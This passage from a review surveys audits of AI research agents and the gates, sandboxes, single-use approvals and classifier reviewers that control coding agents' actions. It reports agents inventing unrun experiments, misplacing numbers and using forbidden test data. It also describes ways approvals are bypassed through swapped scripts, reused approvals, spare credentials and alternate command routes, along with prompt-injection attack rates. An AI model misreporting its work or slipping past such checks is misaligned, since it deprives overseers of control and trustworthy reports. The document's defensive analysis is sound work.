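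Shen and colleagues built an auditor, ReAgent, that first compares each claim with the code and then runs the experiments. The comparison step caught seven of those eight cases. Over all 96 repositories, the published rates imply that it caught 23 of the 28 inconsistent ones and wrongly flagged 16 of the 68 consistent ones. Its accuracy was 78%, compared with 71% for a checker that flagged nothing, but this small difference understates its value. As an approver, ReAgent would have passed 57 repositories, of which five (9%) were inconsistent, compared with 29% of all 96.

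Two other auditors using the same model did much worse. Codex, a general programming agent, caught 19 of the 28 inconsistencies and wrongly flagged 47 repositories. A version of Luo and colleagues' detector flagged 94 of the 96 repositories, so it caught every inconsistency, but its flags were almost uninformative. Shen and colleagues had adapted that detector from a somewhat different task, which may partly explain its poor result. All the repositories came from one system, and three Claude models proposed the candidate faults that people then confirmed. People rechecked the repositories where the models had found nothing, but the count may still omit faults that are hard for those models to detect.

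*Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) traced individual numbers in submissions to a benchmark called *Into the Unknown*. Nine agents each attempted 15 open research problems, and only 21 of the 135 submissions passed a model judge's integrity check. The researchers labelled 256 numerical claims from 18 submissions by hand. About four in five of the unsupported numbers were in the agent's files but belonged to a different experiment, measure or run. Meng and colleagues found the same fault in the AI Scientist-v2's scores.

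The most obvious automatic check, a program that searches the files for each reported number, would accept between 87% and 95% of misplaced numbers. Alfaqeeh and colleagues wrote a stricter program that also tests whether the words around a number point to the right record. It certified only about a quarter of the claims it examined, 85 in all, and people judged 78 of those to be traceable. Most of the claims it did not certify were traceable too. As an approver it would reject far too much sound work, so the researchers recommend sending uncertified claims to a person. A language model given the same evidence recovered more of the sound claims but accepted about three times as many misplaced numbers as the stricter program.

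The result of the integrity check depends on the judge. When the researchers re-marked 30 submissions with a different model and setup, twice as many passed. The low pass rate of 21 in 135 is therefore partly due to the strictness of the original judge.

### Linked records and scattered logs

A checker who has the logs may still miss the relevant line. *DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026) describes a research system that saves every query, result and code version in one linked record. An *audit agent*, which takes no part in the research, can search this record and answer a scientist's questions about it.

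To test auditing, the researchers took 50 claims from each of three systems that had worked on classifying variable stars: DiscoveryAgent, another AI scientist called Kosmos, and a coding agent running in a loop. They altered 25 of each system's claims to make the results look better, and repeated this with five different selections. A model then had to identify the false claims and cite evidence from the system's records.

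With GPT-5.6-Sol as the auditor, the F1 score on DiscoveryAgent's linked records was 0.965, about what it would score by finding 24 of the 25 false claims and raising one false alarm. Scores were lower on the other two systems' records, which spread the evidence over notebooks, logs and output files, and the drop was larger for weaker auditors. When the auditor had only the reports, its F1 was between 0.135 and 0.315. Flagging all 50 claims would have scored 0.67, so the auditor must have missed most of the false ones.

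Auditors can miss errors when the evidence is scattered across files. One altered Kosmos claim gave the coverage of a colour band as 58.7% instead of 44.3%. Only three of six auditors noticed, because the true figure was in a separate file that the data summary only pointed to.

In the coding agent's report, the researchers had removed a warning that the agent used the same validation set to choose its model and to measure the model's final performance. Readers needed the warning because, as with the drug trial's cut-offs, choosing the version that does best on a set of data inflates its score on that set. All three auditors missed the removal. The evidence was still in the logs, but it was spread over separate experiments, and an auditor had to connect them to see that the set had been used for both purposes, which is much harder than looking up a number.

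These results favour linked records, but they come from the team that built DiscoveryAgent, and each system's records covered a different project with different claims. The advantage remained after the researchers allowed for the difficulty and type of the altered claims. A better-controlled test would have the same auditor check the same claims from one project twice, once with linked records and once with those records scattered.

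The researchers also changed only the reports and left the records intact, so the correct information was always in the records. If an agent makes a mistake during the research, the record and the report may agree. The same can happen when an agent writes its own log, as Song's host session did when it saved the reviews.

A small test with people points in the same direction. Eight reviewers had an hour to find errors planted in a research paper. Four had the paper and code, and the other four also had the linked records and an audit agent. The second group found an average of 3.5 planted errors each, compared with 0.25 in the first. Queen and colleagues describe this as 14 times as many, but the first group found only one planted error between them, so the ratio could have been very different with another four people. The test also can't separate the benefit of the records from that of the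 agent that searches them.

### Detecting an error and preventing one

An early enough audit can keep an error out of the published result. While building a model that predicts the effects of protein mutations, DiscoveryAgent downloaded test data that it had been told to avoid. An audit agent traced the download to a particular round. Queen and colleagues restored the state saved at the end of the fifth round, blocked the source and reran the later rounds. They could do this because they had saved the earlier states and hadn't yet released the result.

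An audit also helps a designer decide which earlier check to add. If it finds invented references, the designer could fill the bibliography from database records. If it finds that the writing model picked a score from the wrong run, a program could insert the score instead, or compare the text with the record, as CONFIRM does.

Counting errors in finished papers doesn't measure how many such a check would prevent. ScientistOne also differs from the other four systems in how it searches the literature, runs experiments and writes, so its cleaner papers can't be credited to the Claim Verifier alone. Its lack of invented references is probably due more to the database. To measure the verifier's effect, an experimenter could run ScientistOne on the same problems with and without it, and have someone else audit both sets of papers. The experimenter would also need to count the sound claims the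 verifier removed, because they don't appear in the finished papers.

### Figures

There appears to be no published error rate for figures drawn by AI agents. None of the four checks in the ScientistOne audit covers figures, although ScientistOne's papers averaged 3.8 figures each and AutoResearchClaw's averaged 4.3. A paper could pass all four checks with a bar chart as misleading as the drug trial's. An error rate per paper would also be misleading, because it would give the AI Scientist-v2 a perfect score for 15 papers that had no figures.

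The nearest available data comes from published papers, not agent-written ones. *To Err Is Human* (2025) describes a model-based checker that examined 2,500 papers from two AI conferences and a journal and detected an average of 4.66 mistakes per paper. Tables and figures together accounted for 9.3% of these mistakes, or about 0.4 per paper. That share depends on how well the checker reads figures compared with formulas and text, and it doesn't measure the proportion of figures that were wrong.

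The evidence on agents consists only of individual cases. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025) covers a system that tries to extend an existing paper. In at least two of the system's papers, the text claimed findings that weren't evident from the figures. Others described extra experiments that the system had never run, even though its instructions forbade this. These inventions tended to appear in the secondary analyses, where a human reviewer is less likely to notice them than in the main results.

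Errors in how a figure is drawn need different checks from errors in how the text interprets it. A fixed rule check, like the one in the redesigned drug trial, can catch drawing errors. Deciding whether the text follows from the figure takes judgement. An auditor could test whether it does by giving people the figure without the text and asking them what it shows.

### The decision to submit

In the best-known case, the AI Scientist-v2 wrote the papers, but people decided whether to submit and publish them. Sakana AI's team submitted three of the system's manuscripts for blind review at a workshop of the 2025 ICLR conference. One scored above the acceptance threshold, and the team withdrew it, as they had agreed beforehand.

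The reviewers' approval is weak evidence that the paper was sound, because they had no reason to suspect the kind of selection that Luo and colleagues later found in the system's logs. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, add that a developer can submit many papers and announce only the acceptances. They also cite experiments at the NeurIPS conference in which two committees judged the same papers and disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions.

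Kirgis and colleagues used better-informed reviewers. They gave the research question of each of two unpublished papers to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days and $3,000 of model use. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agents' papers as they would conference submissions, giving one 2 out of 6 and the other 1, both clear rejections. They objected to poorly justified experiments, conclusions that went far beyond the evidence, and writing that was hard to follow. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol had similar problems.

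Each agent could send its draft to a *subagent*, a second agent that it started, which saw only the draft and a conference review form. In about fifteen rounds of revision, the subagents never recommended acceptance, and they raised many of the objections that the human experts made later. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but kept the same weak experiments. One outside reviewing tool was more lenient and recommended accepting early drafts. Both agents gave its verdict too much weight and cited it in their final reports.

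The subagent was only a reviewer, because the agent could submit a paper despite a rejection. The researchers' one real barrier was a rule that the agent had to explore the question for 48 hours before writing. But they let a subagent waive the rule if it judged the exploration sufficient, and one agent finished exploring after five hours.

It isn't clear how much a binding review would have helped. Both papers deserved rejection, so we can't tell from the experiment whether the subagents recognised poor work or would have rejected anything. Meng and colleagues' automated reviewer was at least somewhat selective, accepting 9 of the 75 audited papers, six of them by ScientistOne. But it ran on the same Gemini model that had written the papers, and nobody checked its verdicts against those of human experts.

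A simple page-limit rule, enforced by a program, would have stopped both of the agents' papers, because each ran onto a tenth page and the conference allows nine. One of them also had no figures in its main text, while the original paper had 15.

The experiment covers only two research questions, and the graders had their own preferred approach to each and knew that an AI had written the papers. But the faults they found were the kind that the audits described earlier would probably miss. Kirgis and colleagues read the agents' logs and code and found no sign of hidden or misrepresented results. The agents had dropped more marketable claims when the evidence went against them and had supplied a script to reproduce every result, but someone still had to judge whether those results answered the question.

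## Tests of a gate between a proposed action and its execution

The agents in Kirgis and Kapoor's experiment could submit a paper themselves, even if their reviewing subagents had rejected it. With a *gate*, the agent can only send a request to a separate program, and the action happens only if that program allows it. Researchers have built gates for agents that run commands, edit files or manage servers, and have tested how many harmful actions get past the gates and how much useful work they block.

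### From a request to its effect

Jing's four-role design, published in a single-author preprint in September 2026, divides the path from proposal to execution into steps. For example, an agent might propose deleting a temporary file.

1. The planner drafts the action. It can write an ordinary text command or fill in a typed request, which contains an operation from a fixed list, the full path of the file and arguments in a set format.
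2. The policy gate, which is ordinary code with a 17-rule policy file, returns a verdict. "Allow" lets the action go ahead. "Deny" stops it unless someone explicitly overrides the verdict. "Ask" holds it until a person approves, and silence counts as a refusal.
3. The executor checks that the approval is valid and then runs the action.
4. The system adds every verdict, execution and outcome to a record that only accepts new entries, which the auditor later reviews.

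Typed requests are easier for a gate to check than text commands because they allow much less variation. Many different text commands can perform the same deletion, and a rule that checks commands has to match all of them.

The agent cannot write to the gate, its rules or the record. Otherwise it could change the rules and in effect approve its own actions.

### An approval for one exact file

Suppose the agent writes a script, cleanup.py, that deletes last month's temporary files. The gate reads the script and approves the request to run cleanup.py. Before the executor runs it, another step of the same job saves a different script under that name, which clears a different folder. The executor then runs the new script and deletes files that nobody agreed to delete. This can happen without bad intent, and the record will show the action as approved.

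To prevent this, the gate can store a hash of the script when it approves it. The executor recomputes the hash just before running the script and refuses if it has changed. The first version of Jing's system hashed the request but not the file it referred to. Jing tested seven ways of changing things after approval, using a decoy file, and two of them deleted the decoy. None of the seven ran after the fix. The benchmark also has 31 cases of altered files and misused approvals, and the executor's check raised the share blocked from 61.3% to 90.3%.

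A hash doesn't help if the script stays the same but the circumstances change. Running the original cleanup.py may be harmless today but could cause harm next week if someone has since put the only copy of a dataset in that folder. Each approval should therefore also be valid for only one use. An earlier version of Jing's system blocked 77.8% of attempts to reuse an approval, and this rose to 100% when approvals became single-use. The executor itself records that it has used an approval, because if a later step did this and failed, the approval would still be valid.

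Other systems have had the same problems. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) examines 17 security advisories about faults that the makers of three deployed agent products had fixed. In 12, the product ran something the approval didn't cover. In the other five, the approval still applied after a later change, such as a rewritten script. Thirteen of the advisories concern one product, so the sample doesn't show how common these problems are.

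An approval can also lapse while the file stays the same. If a manager withdraws approval for a software release, the release file still has the right hash. Santos-Grueiro proposes that the service making the change should check, in the same indivisible step, that a current approval covers exactly that change. In one test, agents built with the LangChain framework attempted 28 changes after an approval had stopped applying. The unmodified software made all 28, and the added check refused them all. The check and the scoring used the same rule, so this result mainly shows that the check works as designed. In a separate timing test, the checking software added less than a millisecond on average.

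Strict approvals also block some harmless work. When Santos-Grueiro tied an approval to the version of a whole record, a change to an unrelated field invalidated the approval. When 16 workers each had an approval to update the same record, one succeeded and the other 15 had to start again because the first update had changed the version.

### One approval, two payments

Single-use approvals don't prevent an action from being repeated if the system can issue a second approval for the same decision. *Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent whose user has confirmed a $500 transfer. The transfer succeeds, but the acknowledgement gets lost. The agent can't tell whether the money moved, so it requests a new single-use approval, receives it, and sends the $500 again. The user has now paid twice after confirming one payment, although the agent used each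 approval only once.

This can happen whenever an agent retries a step, restarts after a crash or hands work to another agent. Xu and colleagues ran 10,152 trials in which agents got an uncertain result from a high-risk action, and the agents often made an equivalent request again.

One way to prevent duplicate payments is to keep a permanent record of the action, the user's confirmation and the number of times the action may happen. A second request for the same transfer returns the existing entry instead of creating a new approval. The executor marks the entry as in progress before it contacts the bank, and sends the same reference number with every retry so that the bank can recognise a duplicate. If the bank ignores the reference number, the record can't guarantee that only one payment goes through.

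*Agenra* (2026) presents a language for writing agents' permissions in which each approval covers one exact call and expires after the first attempt, even if that attempt fails. This prevents one approval from triggering two calls, but someone has to approve a failed call again before the agent can retry it.

### Telling the model to ask first

Jing tested an alternative to a gate, which is to instruct the model to get approval before doing anything dangerous. Claude Opus 5, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GPT-6 Astra each received this instruction and answered 150 test cases, five times each. In the 447 readable answers about openly dangerous operations, the models permitted the operation 349 times (78.1%).

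That figure counts a request for confirmation as permission. Jing reasons that when an agent works alone, nobody else can answer, so the agent may in effect approve its own request. If an attentive person is there to answer, a model that asks before a dangerous deletion has done what the instruction required. The 78.1% is therefore an upper limit on what would go ahead in a supervised system. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% because it never refused outright, but it asked for confirmation in 32.7% of its answers across all cases, including harmless ones.

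The wording of the test may also have mattered. Jing reports that one model treated "please execute this" as authorisation, which is reasonable if the person making the request is also entitled to approve it. Stating in the instruction who could approve might have worked better.

The models were also inconsistent. Their five answers to the same case agreed only 48.7% to 71.3% of the time, even at the setting meant to minimise random variation. A designer who tried each case once could easily conclude that an instruction worked when it would fail on the next run.

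Models can follow an approval rule quite well if they know that an approval has ended. Santos-Grueiro told five models to make a change only while its approval and the conditions behind it still held, then altered the approval or a condition during the task. GPT-5.6 Sol completed an unauthorised change in 25 of 36 runs when it wasn't notified, but in only one when it was. Notice reduced the number of runs with an unauthorised change from 26 to 15 for a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, and in 12 of those 15 it had sent the change before the notice could arrive. A check at the moment of the change can solve this timing problem, which better instructions can't.

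*Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026) separates what a model attempts from what the system carries out. Four models received a prompt requiring authorisation for high-risk calls, but their context also contained misleading text. Three attempted a forbidden call at least 99% of the time, while the fourth never did. An external check rejected every unauthorised call, regardless of which model made it.

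### What the gate and the sandbox each stopped

Jing compared several versions of the system on the same benchmark. The main measure uses 117 harmful actions worded to get past the rules. The table also gives the share of openly dangerous operations that each version permitted and the share of 54 harmless tasks that it refused. The percentages for openly dangerous operations are consistent with the 74 such cases in the benchmark. A request for confirmation again counts as permission.

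| Version | Disguised harmful actions permitted | Openly dangerous operations permitted | Harmless tasks refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 98.3% | 100% | 0% |
| Rules applied to text commands | 43.6% | 31.1% | 0% |
| Full gate | 30.8% | 29.7% | 0% |
| Full gate with a sandbox | 7.7% | 23.0% | 11.1% |

The prompted models' 78.1% is best compared with the 23.0% in the last row, since both concern openly dangerous operations. The prompted models permitted 94.7% of disguised actions, compared with 7.7% for the full system. Neither comparison is exact, because the prompted models were tested on only a sample of the cases, but sampling is unlikely to explain such large differences.

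A *sandbox* is a feature of the operating system that limits which files a program can change. It doesn't depend on who proposed or approved an action, and a designer could put one around a single agent that does everything itself. Any improvement from the sandbox is therefore evidence that confinement helps, not that separating roles does.

In the table, basic rules stopped 64 of the 117 disguised actions, the rest of the full gate stopped another 15, and the sandbox stopped another 27. The sandbox therefore accounts for about a quarter of all the actions stopped, and it stopped about 70% of the 38 that the full gate had let through. The 15 came from several changes made together, so Jing can't attribute them to any one feature.

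These shares depend on the order in which Jing added the parts. No version had a sandbox without a gate, and a sandbox added first might have stopped many of the 64 actions that the table lists as stopped by the basic rules. In a separate test, Jing ran 88 harmful commands with and without the real sandbox. The sandbox by itself stopped 45 commands that ran without it, and every command that failed without it also failed with it.

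The benchmark also tests only part of the four-role design. It starts with prewritten actions, so no planning model takes part, and the auditor acts only afterwards. The results are evidence for placing fixed rules outside the model, but they don't show that adding a separate planner or auditor would reduce harm.

The 7.7% comes from a simulation of the sandbox. When Jing ran 94 of the harmful commands against the real sandbox, 66 gave a usable result and five of those (7.6%) had an effect. The two rates are close by coincidence, because the simulation had predicted that five other commands would work. Of the five that did work, three deleted files inside the agent's own workspace, and only one clearly affected a file that the sandbox should have protected.

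### What the gate and sandbox refused

The full system refused six of the 54 harmless tasks, or 11.1% (95% confidence interval 5.2% to 22.2%). The simulation originally refused 11, but on review Jing found that five of those only read files and that the real sandbox would have allowed them.

The gate refused none of the six. Its rules allowed work in a temporary folder that the sandbox didn't let the agent change, so the gate approved some tasks that then failed. A designer could avoid many of the sandbox's refusals by giving the gate and the sandbox the same list of permitted folders.

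Until that is fixed, the sandbox's value depends on how often harmful actions occur. If one in 100 proposed actions were harmful and disguised like those in the benchmark, then for every 10,000 actions the sandbox would stop about 23 harmful ones that the gate had missed and refuse about 1,100 harmless ones. The sandbox would be worth having only if a harmful action did more than about 48 times as much damage as a harmless one did good. That is plausible for deleting a company's records but unlikely for editing a draft.

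The 11.1% leaves out the time people spend answering requests for confirmation. Jing's convention counts such a request as permission, so a gate that asked about every harmless task would have a refusal rate of zero. The prompted models' low refusal rates also leave out this time. Claude Opus 5 asked for confirmation in 28.0% of its answers on harmless tasks, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did so in 62.7%.

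### Faults that design review missed

Jing found four faults in the system by running the benchmark, and none by reviewing the design. Two of them led to the requirements that an approval must cover the exact file and work only once. Another was a programming error that made some typed requests always fail. The system treated these failures as refusals, so the error only made the gate look stricter.

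The fourth fault was that the record lost entries when several processes wrote to it at once. With two processes, 9.66% of the entries disappeared, and with eight, 31.32% did. Making the processes take turns stopped the losses in later tests, but each write took about four and a half times as long. The record was complete in the earlier test because only one process wrote to it at a time.

Saltzer and Schroeder's warning about relying on a remembered result of an earlier check applies directly to the changed script. Jing reviewed a system Jing had also designed, so the results don't prove that an independent reviewer would have missed the same faults. But they are a good reason to include tests that actually delete a decoy file or reuse an old approval. A test that checks only the gate's verdict would have recorded an ordinary approval in both cases.

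Even after the repairs, the system stopped in only 87.5% of the tests in which Jing deliberately caused a fault, such as a missing policy file or a record that the system couldn't write to.

### Writing a program without being able to run it

Approving an action is harder when the agent writes the program that carries it out. *L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) describes Amazon software for running agents in which no party should both write and run the same program.

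In the simplest case, an agent edits a Makefile, which lists the commands for building software. Only a person can approve the Makefile. The approval is a hash of the Makefile and the scripts it calls, so any edit to them cancels the approval, and the model can't add instructions when the file runs. Unlike Jing's approvals, this one stays valid for repeated runs until the files change, which suits a routine build but would be dangerous for a payment.

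L3M can also divide the work between two agents, a builder and a runner. The builder writes and compiles a program but can't run it. The runner can run the program but can't change it, and may only write to a new output folder. If the builder follows a malicious instruction, the resulting program does nothing until someone hands it to the runner. The builder also needs a sandbox, because compiling can itself run code. L3M doesn't require this arrangement.

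In L3M, whether other actions need review depends on what they could do. An agent can act without review if the system can undo the action or if a permission already limits the action's reach. Otherwise, a second model reviews it. If the two models still disagree after a short exchange, a person decides. If nobody is present, the system uses an answer the operator chose beforehand. The second model is an approver if that answer is no, but only a reviewer if it is yes.

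Eisenach and colleagues tested how these limits affected useful work, using 37 tasks from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work. The table gives the share of tasks solved in at least one of three attempts. Every arrangement used Claude Opus 5.

| Arrangement | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Claude Code, with permission checks off | 59.5% |
| L3M with a command line, no review | 41.7% |
| L3M with a command line and review, unresolved actions approved | 40.5% |
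| L3M with a command line and review, unresolved actions refused | 43.2% |
| L3M with only actions that need no review | 27.0% |

Removing the command line reduced the number of solved tasks by about a third. The number of successful attempts fell by nearly half, from 34 to 18. The gap between Claude Code and L3M with an unreviewed command line can't be due to review. Eisenach and colleagues attribute much of it to not having tuned L3M's instructions and tools.

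Review made no significant difference to the share of tasks solved, but it increased model calls by about 85%. Only 2.4% of reviewed actions ended in a disagreement that a person would need to settle. This suggests that review would demand little of people's time, but the test didn't measure how many harmful actions the reviewer would catch. Eisenach and colleagues rely on the permissions, not the reviewer, as the security boundary. They have mathematical proofs about many of the individual checks, but not about the whole system.

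### Checking the reason as well as the action

An action can satisfy every rule and still be a mistake. *Sovereign Agentic Loops* (He and Yu, 2026) describes a system for managing cloud servers in which every model output is only a proposal with a stated reason. A separate control program first applies fixed rules, such as a ban on deleting active production databases. It then compares the reason with measurements from the servers. If the model proposes shutting down a server because its processor is overloaded, but the processor is running at 15% of capacity, the program rejects the proposal.

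The control program carries out approved proposals with credentials that expire when the action ends, and it records each decision with a hash that links it to the previous entry. The control program has the servers' real names, but the model receives only placeholders, so the design separates information as well as authority.

He and Yu tested a prototype on 10,000 simulated proposals, 2,500 of them unsafe. The rules stopped 2,325 of these (93%), and the comparison with measurements stopped the other 175. The checks added a median delay of 12.4 milliseconds. He and Yu don't report a false rejection rate, but they say they replayed all 7,500 harmless actions after execution, which implies the system refused none of them.

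The unsafe proposals, like most of CONFIRM's flawed controls, contained exactly the faults the checks test for. A model could correctly report that a server is overloaded and still propose the wrong remedy. If no rule covered that remedy, both checks would pass the proposal.

The design also depends on every change going through the control program. If the agent has a second set of credentials for the same servers, it can use them to make changes that the control program cannot block.

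## What deployed agents and recorded incidents show

Commercial coding agents can have the same weakness as He and Yu's design, since a product may require approval on one route to a file and leave another open. Chen and colleagues, whose *AuthorityLens* supplied the earlier example of three banks, looked for such routes in OpenAI's Codex, Google's Gemini CLI and OpenCode. They listed 599 outcomes, such as deleting a file outside the project folder or reading a file of credentials, and worked out which parties had to act together to cause each one.

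### The smallest group that can act

For each outcome, Chen and colleagues look for groups of parties that can bring it about and need every member to do so. In the first bank, nobody can pay the client, so there is no such group. In the second, the case handler can pay alone, so the smallest group has one member. In the third, the case handler requests the payment and the payment reviewer approves it, so the smallest group has two. If the third bank also employed a manager who could pay alone, the smallest group would have one member, even if the bank kept its two-person procedure.

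The table shows this measure for the main settings of the three products. "Yolo" is Gemini CLI's name for a setting that rarely asks the user anything.

| Product and setting | Possible outcomes, of 599 | Outcomes one party can bring about alone | Average size of smallest group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, user approves | 597 | 318 | 1.47 |
| Codex, model approves | 597 | 318 | 1.47 |
| Codex, Full Access | 599 | 599 | 1.00 |
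| OpenCode, Build | 537 | 537 | 1.00 |
| OpenCode, Plan | 537 | 537 | 1.00 |
| Gemini CLI, Default | 552 | 79 | 1.86 |
| Gemini CLI, Default with model review | 552 | 11 | 2.84 |
| Gemini CLI, Yolo | 552 | 545 | 1.01 |
| Gemini CLI, Yolo with model review | 552 | 11 | 1.99 |

Full Access adds only two new outcomes to what Codex can do. Its main effect is to let the agent bring about, on its own, the 279 outcomes that otherwise need a second party, either the user or a reviewing model.

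OpenCode's Plan setting blocks the agent's built-in file editor, but the agent can still change files from the command line or hand the job to another agent. A single party can therefore bring about the same 537 outcomes as in the Build setting. Gemini CLI's Plan setting removes the command line and reduces the possible outcomes from 552 to 76. Users can't tell from the shared name that only Gemini CLI's setting reduces the possible outcomes.

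Gemini CLI's model review does not change the number of possible outcomes, 552, but it adds a reviewing model whose approval may be required. In the Default setting, most outcomes then require agreement from the agent, the user and the reviewing model. Only 11 finish before the review.

The table accounts for some ways around the approval rules in Codex and OpenCode, which Chen and colleagues found and reported privately to the developers. Any route they missed could only shrink a smallest group, so the products may separate authority less than the table suggests. The averages also give every outcome equal weight, from reading one file to deleting a database.

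### Agents that start other agents

Coding agents can start further agents to help them. To find out whether this divides authority or copies it, Chen and colleagues give each party a score. For each outcome, the party gets 1 divided by the size of the smallest group that needs it, or 0 if no group does. The score is the average over all 599 outcomes. When the user approves Codex's requests, the main agent can bring about 318 outcomes alone and 279 with the user, so its score is

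(318 + 279/2) / 599 = 0.764

An agent that Codex starts inherits the main agent's permissions and also scores 0.764. The main agent's own score stays the same however many agents it starts, which is how authority replication appears in this measure. By contrast, requiring model review in Gemini CLI's Yolo setting lowers the main agent's score from 0.916 to 0.468, because the agent then needs the reviewer's consent for almost everything.

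A helper's job description may have little to do with its permissions. OpenCode's Explore agent is meant to look through code, but it scores 0.896, the same as the main agent, and could cause all 537 outcomes alone. Gemini CLI's Investigator scores only 0.115 without model review because it can do little except read.

The reviewing model in Codex also has more authority than the user it replaces, scoring 0.457 compared with 0.233. It can bring about 134 outcomes by itself. The main agent could already bring about the same 134 outcomes alone, so this doesn't remove a check, but it means the reviewer can act as well as approve. A designer could avoid this by letting the reviewer return only a verdict.

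### People who approve nearly everything

Chen and colleagues count a reviewer as a separate party even if it reviews carelessly, and they themselves supplied the approval decisions in their experiments. Codex therefore gets the same score whether its user reads every request or approves them all without looking.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent accepted 93% of permission requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports 97%. Most requests are probably harmless, so these rates can't show whether users would refuse a dangerous one.

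Anthropic tested this by hiring 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. At some point in each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if approved. The testers refused it in 143 cases (13.6%). They refused it about 17% of the time when it appeared early in a session and about 5% of the time when it appeared after 50 or more requests. By the formula for released errors, approvers like these would lower the odds that an approved command is dangerous by at most 13.6%, even if they never refused a harmless one.

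The testers worked in a prepared environment with none of their own code at risk, so developers may be more careful in their own projects. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, since it was about to replace these requests with a model's decisions. But the commands were obviously dangerous, and refusals fell during a session, as one would expect if people stop reading repetitive requests.

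Users are much less likely to approve a plan from Claude Code than an individual command, and they reject 39% of plans. Some of those plans may have been sound but not what the user wanted, so this figure doesn't measure how often users catch mistakes. But it suggests that people engage more with one decision about what to do than with a long series of decisions about individual commands.

Many users also let agents run some or all commands without approval. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some commands run without a prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks off. OpenAI found that a sizeable minority of its own Codex users allowed every command beginning with "python", which lets an agent run almost any program it writes.

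### Models as approvers

In August 2026, Anthropic made a model the default approver in Claude Code for its Pro, Max and Team plans. In this *auto mode*, fixed rules allow actions such as reading files and editing inside the project folder. A separate model, the classifier, checks most other actions before they happen.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its tools. Anthropic withholds the explanations so that the agent can't persuade the classifier to allow something harmful. When Anthropic included the withheld material, the classifier did worse on a test of actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. A version that received only the commands missed the fewest harmful actions, but it blocked things the user had plainly asked for. Anthropic gives no figures for these comparisons, and it thinks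 leaving material out may help simply because shorter text is easier to judge. The comparisons still support the idea that an approver can do better without the producer's reasoning, as long as it has the user's request.

In the experiment with testers, the classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (89%), including 800 that testers had approved. Testers refused only six of the 116 it missed. Requiring both approvals would therefore still have let through 110 dangerous commands, a very small gain for interrupting a person at every request. Testers refused 14.6% of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5.2% of those it missed, so the errors of a person and a model can evidently be correlated too.

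Real mistakes are harder to catch than planted ones. In March, Anthropic tested the classifier on 52 actions from real sessions in which its agents had attempted more than the user wanted. It missed 17% of them (95% confidence interval roughly 9% to 30%). In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented. For example, a user's request to "clean up the PR" doesn't authorise overwriting the project's history. An approval that doesn't specify the exact file creates a similar problem, but here the approver has to infer the approval itself from a conversation.

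The classifier also works in two stages, either of which can allow an action. A fast first stage allows the action or flags it, and the second stage reviews only flagged actions. The first stage alone missed 6.6% of the 52 harmful actions and blocked 8.5% of 10,000 ordinary ones. Adding the second stage raised the misses to 17% and reduced the wrongly blocked actions to 0.4%, which is the effect Sah and Stiglitz predicted for two approvers when either can approve alone. If ten in every 10,000 actions were harmful, adding the second stage would let through about one more harmful action and avoid about 800 wrong refusals.

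When one agent delegates a task to another, the instruction looks to the second agent like a message from the user, which can hide that nobody authorised the task. Anthropic therefore also runs the classifier at the point of delegation, when the user's actual request is still available to the classifier.

The classifier's miss rate depends heavily on the test. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises a stress test with 128 ambiguous server-management scenarios, in which auto mode missed 81% of the risky actions. Many of the missed actions were file edits, which the fixed rules allowed without consulting the classifier. This shows how a broad exemption can let risky actions bypass an approver. Because the scenarios were all ambiguous, the test can't establish the miss rate in ordinary use.

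Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety monitoring had flagged. A model graded them for serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, which appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with human approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose their own mode and may have kept manual approval for riskier work. The monitoring may also flag harmless sessions more often in auto mode, which would lower the percentage without preventing any harm. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

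### Automatic review in Codex

Codex requires approval only for actions outside its sandbox. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, describe a model that approves or rejects these actions in place of the user. They argue that a separate model should decide because the main agent is under pressure to finish its task and may treat approval as an obstacle. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation, only the reviewer changes, while the sandbox and its limits stay the same. The two approval settings therefore have the same numbers in the table.

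In an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox and needed no approval. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. After four of the refusals, the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user. Most of the protection therefore has to come from the sandbox, because more than nine in ten actions never reach the reviewer.

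In tests with invented cases, the reviewer refused 90.3% of actions that exceeded the user's intent. It approved 99.1% of real requests, but this figure is harder to interpret because the test included only requests that users had approved. If those users were as inattentive as Anthropic's testers, the reviewer may have been right to refuse some requests and wrong to approve others. In red-teaming, people and models deliberately trying to defeat the system also found ways to mislead the reviewer. Trębacz and colleagues warn that it would not stop a model that hid its intentions behind harmless-looking requests.

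An evaluation that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs compared the same model with and without a reviewer. It used 72 scenarios, each run ten times, in which the agent read text containing hidden malicious instructions. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03% of the time in Codex's Full Access setting and 5.83% with automatic review, a reduction of about 70%. Full Access removes the sandbox as well as the reviewer, so some of that reduction may be due to the sandbox. OpenAI has since released a newer version of the reviewer.

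No attack succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time even without auto mode, so this result shows very little about what the classifier adds.

### When reviewers can't keep up

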